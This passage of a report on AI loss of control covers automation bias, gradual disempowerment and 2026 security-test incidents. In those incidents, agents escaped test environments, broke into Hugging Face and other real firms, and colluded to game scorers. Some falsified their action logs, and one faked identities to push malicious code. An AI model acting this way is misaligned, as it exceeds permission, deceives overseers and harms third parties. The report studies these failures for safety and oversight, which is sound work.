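Code reviewers at a larger company describe similar pressure. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the question about review volume, 56 per cent said keeping up had become harder and 22 per cent said it had become easier. When asked about thoroughness, 47 per cent said their reviews fell short of what they wanted more often than before AI, and 19 per cent said this happened less often.

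Developers who used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, perhaps because the most overloaded reviewers were the ones who started using it. Most still found it useful, and 78 per cent said it had improved the quality of their reviews.

A reviewer can normally ask the author why a change is there. In the survey, 49 per cent said that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26 per cent said less often. One interviewee described authors answering "AI just did this and I left it like that". Reviewers also used to check a reliable colleague's code less closely, which makes less sense when the colleague may not have read it.

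Some of this may be progress. In the survey, 71 per cent of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards larger matters such as design and purpose, which may well be a better use of their time than looking for typing errors. But 62 per cent also said that reviewing felt less like a chance to mentor the author, and mentoring is one way junior developers become good reviewers. These percentages are rough, because the survey relies on people's memories of how things were before and only 9 per cent of those invited took part.

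Organizations respond very differently. Newman and colleagues mention that StrongDM, a software company, tells its agents that people must not review code, while the Debian project, which develops a free operating system, requires human review of every change. Both policies are deliberate, but at the company with the doubling goal, the chief technology officer set an output target and human review declined as the volume grew.

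### Forty months to make a law

Legislatures work more slowly than software companies, partly because they deliberately take time to consult the people affected, hold debates and let everyone prepare to comply. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in the meantime, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

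Over those 40 months, the length of task that agents could complete would have grown about 50-fold if it doubled every seven months, the average rate since 2019. Growth has been faster recently. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute puts the doubling time at about four months for tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, which would mean growth of about 1,000-fold over 40 months. A small change in the doubling time therefore makes a large difference over the time it takes to pass a law. However, task length is only one measure of progress, and nobody knows whether the trend will last.

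AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the doubling time further. If a model helps its developers write code and run experiments, they can finish the next model sooner, and that model may help them more. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that this will dramatically accelerate progress before 2030, and equally plausible that progress will continue at its current pace, slow down or stall. Laboratories would still need chips and electricity, and some experiments take weeks to run however quickly someone writes the code.

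Human review would slow them down too, as it did the software developers. A laboratory racing its competitors could remove that delay by letting AI systems check one another's work. It would then have less time for reflection and fewer staff who understood how the new model was developed. Lawmakers rely on such staff to explain the technology being regulated. Officials could use AI to read submissions and monitor for problems, but they would need a way to judge whether its advice was right.

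Governments deciding when to legislate face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too soon, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected. Existing law covers part of the gap. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline's policy did not allow, and a Canadian tribunal later made the airline pay. The tribunal didn't need a law on chatbots because companies were already responsible for what they told customers. Relying on existing law works well when money can repair the loss two years later, but badly when the harm needs a response within days.

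Lawmakers can act quickly when they choose to. California's Senate Bill 53, which requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control, was introduced and passed in 2025. But a government that learns of an incident quickly still needs people who know how to respond.

### How a check becomes a formality

Passive loss of control usually begins with a sensible choice. For example, a benefits office buys a system that drafts decisions, and for the first few months its officials read every draft carefully and find few mistakes. The drafts save hours, so the office takes on more claims with the same staff, and officials have less time for each claim.

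The officials then begin to rely too much on the drafts. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when there is reason to doubt it. It is hard to avoid when the machine is nearly always right, since an official who reads 600 correct drafts in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. She still signs the form, so to outsiders a person appears to be in charge.

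Requiring several people to approve something does not ensure that they review it. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took to mock the country's democracy movement. Chin and colleagues relate that, according to the company's investigation, staff had asked an AI tool for a rhyming slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed without opening the attachments. The chief executive lost his job. Inattentive managers approved bad advertisements long before AI, and the slogan was reportedly added later without anyone submitting it for approval, so the case shows a weak process more than blind trust in a machine. But AI allows a company to put far more material through such a process.

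People may also lose the skills needed to take over from AI. Chin and colleagues report studies in which doctors found fewer precancerous growths in the bowel after using AI regularly. In one of three randomised trials, people who had practised fractions with an AI assistant solved 57 per cent of test problems after researchers removed it without warning, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had it. The fractions result comes from a single session, and the effect may fade with practice. In an office that has used AI for ten years, the officials who knew how to judge a claim may have retired, and their successors may never have learned how.

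This kind of decline isn't inevitable. A study of management consultants found that those who questioned an AI's answers, or gave it only selected tasks, gained skills, while those who handed over the whole job did not. Losing a skill can also be harmless. Few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, and they are better off with matches. But this holds only while the replacement remains available and people can tell when it fails, and matches meet both conditions much more easily than a model that assesses disability claims.

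Competition makes human review look wasteful. If one insurer has people read every claim and another pays in seconds, customers may prefer the second, forcing the first to rush its reviews or lose business. Even an insurer that wants careful review can end up without it. Stix and colleagues expect such economic and strategic pressure to bring AI systems into more critical work with wider permissions. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. An ordinary malfunction could be enough, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. Their argument is based on incentives, and they don't estimate how likely any particular disaster is.

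In 2024, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, in under two minutes each instead of eleven, and it reduced its workforce. Service quality then fell, especially in unusual cases. Klarna's chief executive admitted that the company had gone too far in relying on AI, and it started hiring again.

Klarna had several advantages that the benefits office may lack. Its customers noticed bad service quickly and could leave, whereas a person who wrongly loses a disability payment can't switch to another provider. Klarna could also find and afford people who knew how to do the work.

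### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they can't function without people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people find them worth repeating. If AI takes over these roles, people lose much of the influence that came from being needed, even if no AI system plots against anyone.

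Firms that replace workers with cheaper AI outcompete those that don't. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, so firms gain less by making what people want. A growing share of the economy might then consist of AI-run firms supplying one another. Economic output could rise throughout, so people watching the usual statistics would see no warning.

Culture could change in a similar way. People have always shaped it by deciding which songs, stories and beliefs to pass on. AI systems can now write the stories and also choose who sees them. There is some evidence that this choice affects people's views. Chin and colleagues describe an experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Turning on the automated feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change lasted after they turned it off. The experiment covered only one platform at one time, but if small shifts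 like this built up over years, people might come to want things they would once have rejected.

A state that no longer needed its citizens' taxes or labour would have less reason to listen to them. Officials and soldiers can refuse orders, leak documents or go on strike, but an AI-run tax office or police force might do none of this. Citizens normally use the state to correct the economy, or public debate to correct the state, but Kulveit and colleagues expect people's influence over all three to weaken together. For example, a company that earns money without employing people can spend it on lobbying the state and persuading the public.

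In the milder version of this outcome, people remain comfortable but have little say. In the severe version, they become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" and might struggle to meet their basic needs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described a related fear. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting how much AI systems gain, and strengthening people's means of influence.

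Critics reply that people would still own things and vote. Someone who lives on dividends doesn't need a job, and a citizen with an aligned AI adviser might understand a tax bill better than most members of parliament do today. This reply is serious because the argument allows for obedient AI systems, and a billion well-informed advisers, each loyal to one person, could warn people of the trend that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But people would be relying on institutions that no longer depended on them, since shares are worth something only if courts enforce their owners' rights, and votes matter only if the loser leaves office.

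States also look after many people whose work they do not need, such as pensioners. Norway became rich from oil, which takes few workers to produce, and remained a democracy. Other states used oil money to govern without their citizens' consent. Norway already had strong institutions when it found oil, which suggests that a state can need few workers and stay democratic, and that countries would do well to strengthen their institutions before AI makes much of the workforce unnecessary.

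The argument is hard to test because each early step looks like ordinary automation. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their survey of loss-of-control scenarios because it was too uncertain. The argument also depends on AI replacing people in nearly every important role before societies can adapt.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI will take decades to outpace institutions, if it ever does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies while remaining tools that people controlled. They distinguish inventing a method from developing useful products, and both from the slow process of changing how organisations work. Factory owners needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power because they had to redesign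 their buildings, machines and workers' jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. They cite a tool meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators can require caution.

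Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what an AI system can do from the power it has. A capable system with no access to a bank's accounts can't move the bank's money. Managers, regulators and courts decide how much access to give it, and they can require it to work reliably on less important tasks first. A system that took instructions too literally would fail at a small task long before anyone trusted it with a large one. They think businesses have their own reasons for caution, since a badly controlled system makes expensive mistakes.

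On this view, people can control AI without approving every action. Banks limit fraud with automatic checks, spending caps and the power to reverse a transaction, without anyone looking at each card payment. Engineers have many such methods, including audits, restricted permissions and devices that shut a process down when it leaves its normal range. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their working time on this kind of supervision. If they are right, reviewing only 0.7 per cent of actions could be safe, provided the rest couldn't do much damage.

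Klarna's reversal fits their account, as does much of the evidence on the company with the doubling goal. Its developers were strongly encouraged to use AI and still took ten months to double their output. He and colleagues found a clear gain in parts of the code begun since 2022, where pull requests rose by about 44 per cent when a developer adopted AI. In older code, which most hospitals and government departments resemble more than they do new code, the rise was only about 12 per cent and might have been due to chance.

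Other evidence points to faster change. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that people had adopted AI faster than the personal computer. They put the number of weekly users of leading systems at 700 million or more, though in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than 10 per cent of people used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that asking a chatbot for a recipe is very different from depending on it, but that doesn't apply to a company where AI went from writing almost none of the code to writing most of it in little more than a year.

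The disagreement is largely about what it means for institutions to decide. Narayanan and Kapoor picture a hospital board or a regulator that considers the evidence and grants a system a certain amount of power. In the benefits office, each official reads a little less closely, each budget assumes slightly fewer staff, and after ten years the system has power that no one chose to give it. Both happen, and which is more common in a given field probably depends on whether someone outside has the authority and knowledge to object. Airlines have a regulator that can do so, while an AI company that uses its newest model to develop the next one largely oversees itself.

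A trial period is also less reassuring for AI than for an electric motor, because some models can recognise a test and might mistake a minor job for one. Permissions and spending caps still help because they limit what the system can do, regardless of how it tends to behave. This is a reason to rely more on the methods Narayanan and Kapoor recommend and less on a good track record.

### Whether people were ever in control

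No one runs the world economy or decides what a culture will value. Chin and colleagues cite Lee, who argued in 2021 that people can't lose control to AI because they never had it. They also discuss Watson and Brezovec, who doubt more generally whether anyone can control a social system from outside. On this view, political systems behave more like turbulent ecologies than machines, and outsiders can disturb but not command them. Watson and Brezovec instead recommend "attunement", which means watching how a system works and changing the conditions around it.

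Chin and colleagues reply that this is already a large part of control. A shepherd with a dog can move the flock to another field without steering each sheep. A government that raises the tax on cigarettes can expect fewer people to smoke without deciding who does. If control meant command over every part, nobody would ever have controlled anything larger than a machine, and the word would be useless for telling a well-run country from a collapsing one.

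The objection is right that people were never fully in charge. Many have had little influence over the institutions that ruled them, and some of them might be better off with a fair and patient AI official than a corrupt human one. But people can sometimes correct a system they cannot direct. Nobody controlled the world's chemical industry when scientists found that certain chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans were thinning the ozone layer. Governments could still understand the measurements, agree on a ban and enforce it, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. They could do this because people at every stage understood the problem and had the power to act on it.

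## What tests and incidents show about AI systems acting without authorisation

Dario Amodei found real-world evidence lacking in 2025, but there was more of it a year later. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents in their own security tests had acted against real people or organisations.

All three had been measuring how well the models could hack. In such a test, an agent attacks a practice target and passes if it retrieves a piece of secret text called a flag. To measure the model's full ability, testers usually switch off some of the public version's safeguards, such as the filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous activity. Safety then depends on keeping the agent away from real systems and, if that fails, on the agent itself not attacking them.

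### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

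OpenAI had given the agents a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to get into a practice program through one specified flaw. The instructions warned that any other approach would fail. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. The test's makers estimate that the specified flaw offers no way into 30 to 40 per cent of the programs.

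From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages that other agents could read, and asked for help. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main source for what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that more than 50 agents were using the message board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it and had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

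The agents divided up the work. One with a large computing budget took over the first agent's notes and sent out hundreds of assignments. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' login details exposed on the internet, and on 11 July agents got into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including over 90 per cent of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours. No person had chosen Hugging Face as the target, whereas the spies behind GTG-1002 had chosen theirs.

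The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. The agents had earlier taken over an application run by a customer of another company, Modal.

The attack ended in stages. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all those the investigators had identified as its main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI still had not noticed, and for the next six days agents attacked its own research network, where they gained full administrator access to a group of computers. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin shutting down the runs. It linked them to the attack on Hugging Face the next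 day.

### Why the agents did it

An agent's motive here means the reason it gave, in its written reasoning, for what it did. Such reasoning is imperfect evidence of why an agent acted, but in this case it was unusually explicit.

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and their scores did not improve.

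Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the models were looking for answers, and OpenAI still lists looking up solutions online as a primary driver. On either account, the agents were trying to cheat on a test. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them.

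The agents collected passwords, administrator rights and computing power, much as Omohundro and Bostrom would have predicted. OpenAI found that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and sought whatever access might be useful to the group. This is some evidence for instrumental convergence, but it is weaker than it seems, because agents also learn to collect passwords from hacking tests. There is no sign that the agents sought power for anything beyond the test.

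Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and potentially risky, then weighed these doubts against the goal of finding a solution. Another stopped because it was concerned about harming real infrastructure, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission. A few agents refused to take part because the attack was unethical, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

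Agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing but might help the other agents. OpenAI trains agents to work together on some tasks, and believes this behaviour spread to tasks they were supposed to do alone. If so, the cause resembles the goal misgeneralisation in the coin experiment.

Of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined, at least 20 per cent also showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent falsified parts of it. The falsifications found were small trials. In every case the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. This is only partly reassuring, because people investigating an incident rely on the same record.

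### How far to trust the investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that this did not affect anything important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

The roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to analyse them. It made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had given a malicious code change an innocent description. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The number of agents and messages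 is fairly reliable because it comes from records that people could sample and check, but the account of what the agents were trying to do is less reliable.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July. The investigation therefore did not cover the agents' later attack on OpenAI itself, and the public has only the company's account of that week. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR thinks a full investigation should answer these questions, among others, and acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

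### Three companies and one wrong instruction

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own security tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, so they did not have to break out of that environment.

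Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim. The model was supposed to attack a fictional company whose name happened to match a real company's web address. When it had trouble reaching the fictional company, it attacked the real one, took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

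In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, expecting a fictional company to install it. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from it to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

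In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after it worked out that the application was real and had no connection with the test.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted its security tests the same day. By the next day it had found all three incidents, and it notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. The published account is Anthropic's own, though METR was discussing an independent review with the company.

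These models mistook real companies for part of a test, whereas testers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. A company that trains a model to attack freely in simulations is therefore relying on it to tell a simulation from reality. Mythos 5 failed to do this even when it considered whether its situation was real.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That view is fair for the research model and mostly fair for Mythos 5, though Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 went too far regardless of what it believed. It is least convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but the models faced different situations, so this is weak evidence that newer models behave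 better.

### The British tests

AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave the agents in its tests internet access. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge by seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, however, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

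In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent real people messages and files meant to get them to run malicious code.

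The maintainer refused the code. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because somebody was careful. It investigated the incident itself and planned to have METR review it.

The agents had no instructions to stay away from real people. The legal news service Out-Law notes that AISI had not "explicitly told" them what they could not do on the internet. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its task. But agents did the same in some runs where they had everything they needed. A person hired to test a network would not need to be told not to invent colleagues to deceive a stranger, and AISI had assumed that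 the models' training made such an instruction unnecessary for them too.

AISI later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's classifiers switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against targets outside its task, without being asked to. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

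Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's, but this does not show that Astra is more inclined to attack. Completing an attack takes both ability and inclination, so Sol might have tried as often and failed more. OpenAI's finding that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work could also be correct, because a model can behave better in everyday work and still do more damage when it has a hard hacking task and no filters. For anyone near the target, the number of completed attacks matters more than the number of attempts.

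### How serious the incidents were

Stix and colleagues propose a scale with three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Its two axes are severity and persistence. Severity depends on how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence depends on how hard it is to stop the system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harm it has already set in motion. An agent may be easy to switch off after it has started harm that is hard to stop, such as a blackout that spreads from one power grid to the next.

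The boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control comes from a 2011 US government assessment, under which a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion (about $1.4 billion adjusted for inflation). This was the highest of several thresholds in the assessment. The threshold for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million, so choosing a lower threshold would have classified more events as bounded loss of control.

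Stix and colleagues place an event with a loss of $L$ dollars on their graph at

$$100 \times \frac{\log_{10} L}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}.$$

On the graph, a loss of $550 trillion is placed at 100, the $1.4 billion threshold at 62, and a loss of $1 million at 41. The threshold is 1,400 times as large as the $1 million loss but only 21 points higher, so differences in dollars are more informative than differences in position.

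The Hugging Face break-in belongs below the boundary on both severity and persistence. In severity, it was a deviation. The agents took some data and code and left two companies with a great deal to repair, but nothing in the published accounts suggests losses near $1.4 billion. Its persistence was more troubling. The agents were active for 11 days before OpenAI began stopping them, and they had rebuilt a message board within days of OpenAI wiping an earlier one. Once Hugging Face and OpenAI acted, though, they could shut the agents out. Nobody can fully undo the copying of private data, but the companies could revoke the stolen passwords.

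Anthropic's three incidents were also deviations, but smaller. The malicious software was the hardest to contain because it ran on computers Claude had not chosen, but the registry's security systems removed it automatically. AISI's 19 actions were also deviations and caused little or no harm. AISI's test of Astra is not graded because nothing real was at stake.

Stix and colleagues would not call any of these events loss of control. All 12 concrete scenarios they found in the literature were above the threshold, the smallest at about $30 billion, so they infer that the term should not cover deviations. They accept that a deviation may be an early warning of something worse. OpenAI uses the term more loosely when it describes the break-in as a "warning shot" showing that present capabilities make "loss-of-control incidents" possible. The break-in does not meet the 2026 definition in the *International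 AI Safety Report* either, because although nobody was in control of the agents for 11 days, regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

### Negligence, artefact or early sign

People who agree on these facts still disagree about whether to blame poor security or the model. A company will repair its test environments either way, but it will change how it trains its models only if it blames the model. Both explanations have implications that can be tested against the evidence.

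Investigators found ignored warnings and simple precautions that nobody had taken, as would be expected if the cause was ordinary negligence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. The next day, responders traced a security alert to agents taking part in ExploitGym, but the staff on duty advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Anthropic could have checked whether the test machines were online, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch its test as it ran.

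Competent repairs should fix a problem caused by negligence alone, but OpenAI's repairs in early July did not keep its agents off the internet. The company took the affected service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the route that the agents had used. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet by another route, using a previously unknown flaw. This was hardly a fair test of good security, because OpenAI did not yet understand what it was dealing with. Carelessness also does not explain why the company's own software attacked, since carelessness normally leads to a break-in only if somebody wants to break in.

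The next explanation is that the behaviour was an artefact of asking models to hack, removing their safeguards and giving them impossible tasks. If so, it should cluster on impossible tasks and largely disappear under normal conditions. Much of the evidence fits. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. When OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. Anthropic also says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did.

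A hundredfold reduction may still leave too many attacks when a company runs agents in large numbers. If 2 per cent of 20,000 agents would attack something without the safeguards, that reduction would cut the number from 400 to four. Even a few agents may be enough to involve many others, since one agent's request for help started the message board that 1,200 agents eventually used. Developers also run their newest models internally before the full set of safeguards is in place, so the test conditions partly match how they normally use those models.

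The earliest signs also came from tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, an OpenAI model in training tried to get internet access through an internal service after receiving a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not open. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note asking other agents for the file. Both tasks were impossible, which supports part of the artefact explanation, but missing files, broken links and requests that nobody can fulfil are also common in ordinary work.

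If the incidents were early signs of loss of control, the behaviour should appear in models from different developers, some agents should carry on after recognising that they have no permission, and some should interfere with the means of overseeing them. All three have happened. More capable models should also be able to do more harm in the same situation. AISI's test of Astra gives some support for this, provided that Sol faced the same conditions. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication and the probing of its systems became more common during one of the training runs behind its research model, and that the training had reinforced such probing. This suggests that the model had partly learned the behaviour.

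Other facts count against this explanation, or at least its more dramatic versions. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Anthropic saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join in, and one of Anthropic's models stopped without being told to. None of the agents is known to have fought to stay running once people intervened, which active loss of control would require.

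Out-Law reports that a few commentators suspected a publicity stunt to advertise the models' power, but this does not fit well with the order of events. Hugging Face went to the authorities before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI later had to admit to weeks of missed warnings and paused some of its training. A company may still benefit from its product's dangerous reputation, so outsiders have reason to want investigators the company does not choose.

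The explanations are compatible because they cover different parts of the incidents. Negligence explains why the agents could reach real systems and why it took so long to stop them. Impossible tasks and missing safeguards explain why so many agents misbehaved at once. Neither explains why, among the agents that understood they were attacking a real company, most went ahead and a few refused. That depended on the agents' propensities, and in Hugging Face's case the agents were misaligned in the plain sense that they did what their developer had told them not to do. The incidents are best understood as a real but limited alignment failure that poor security made much worse.

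### The February judgement

When Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, they pointed out that agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass identity checks. The first limit has weakened. OpenAI's agents kept a complicated operation going for days, partly because an agent running out of budget could hand its notes to another. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. A test of single agents could therefore underestimate what many of them can do together.

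The second limit held up better. OpenAI's agents tried to open accounts at Hugging Face, and the company has seen no sign that they succeeded. Mythos 5 failed to get a phone number or the money to pay for one, though it eventually registered the account it needed. AISI's agent set up several false identities on a website, but they did not convince the maintainer.

These incidents do not contradict Bengio and colleagues' judgement under their definition of loss of control. Anthropic found that Claude had not copied itself anywhere or deliberately tried to escape, and AISI's agents did not try to break out of their test environment. The agents also did much of this while nobody was watching closely, so the incidents are poor evidence of whether the agents could evade close monitoring.

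OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it makes this claim in hindsight, having studied the incident to improve the monitors. The monitors also rely on reading a model's chain of thought. The agents in July wrote very frankly about what they were doing, and OpenAI has since found that Astra is less likely to do so.

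## How company policies and laws test for each risk

OpenAI ran ExploitGym to learn how well its models could hack. Hacking ability matters mainly for misuse, because a criminal can do more harm with a model that hacks well. When the agents broke into Hugging Face, the company also learned something about what its models tend to do when they cannot complete a task. Developers need to understand both what models can do and what they tend to do, but their methods for testing ability are much better.

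### Tests and defences against misuse

For misuse, Shah and colleagues start with a person who wants to do harm. The developer works out how that person might use the model, which abilities the plan would require, and what score on test tasks would suggest the model has them. A model that scores well below that level needs no special safeguards against that plan.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes uplift studies, which directly measure how much a model helps people by comparing those who have it with those who do not. If 30 out of 100 volunteers complete a harmless stand-in for dangerous laboratory work with the model's help, and 20 out of another 100 complete it without, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

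If the model has dangerous abilities, the developer tries to keep them from people who would misuse them. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, watches for users who try to get around the refusals, and may offer the riskiest abilities only to vetted customers. It also has to protect the weights, because a thief could run the model without these safeguards.

The developer can then test its safeguards with a "red team", which tries to misuse the model without causing real harm. If the team succeeds, the safeguards need more work. Its failure is weaker evidence that they are adequate, since a real attacker may try for longer. Shah and colleagues therefore propose giving the team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, and keeping it separate from the staff who built them.

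### Tests and defences against loss of control

Keeping criminals away from a model does not protect a company if the model itself is misaligned and the company's own staff are using it. Shah and colleagues propose two defences against misalignment. The first is to train an aligned model. This requires someone to judge the model's work correctly, which becomes harder as the work surpasses what the judge could do, so they want AI systems to help people find the flaws. Developers also have to look for unusual situations in which the training might fail to carry over, as happened in the coin experiment.

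The second line of defence limits the damage if training has failed, by restricting what the model can access and monitoring what it does. If the developer also trains the model not to set off the monitor, the model may learn to hide the unwanted behaviour instead of giving it up, which would make the monitoring less reliable.

Some tests of ability are useful for both risks, because a model that cannot carry out a cyberattack will not do so for a criminal or on its own initiative. If a model can carry one out, testers can assess misuse by playing the part of a criminal and seeing how far they get. Loss of control is harder to assess, because testers need to know what the model would do by itself if it had a real opportunity.

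The two risks can also arise at different times. Outsiders cannot misuse a model until they have access to it, so a test shortly before release can be early enough, provided nobody has stolen the weights. Control could be lost earlier, during training or internal use. Most of the agents on the message board in July ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

### What the companies promise

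Many developers publish a safety framework, which lists the risks they look for, the findings that would call for action, and what they would then do. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic responds with filters, restricted access and security against theft.
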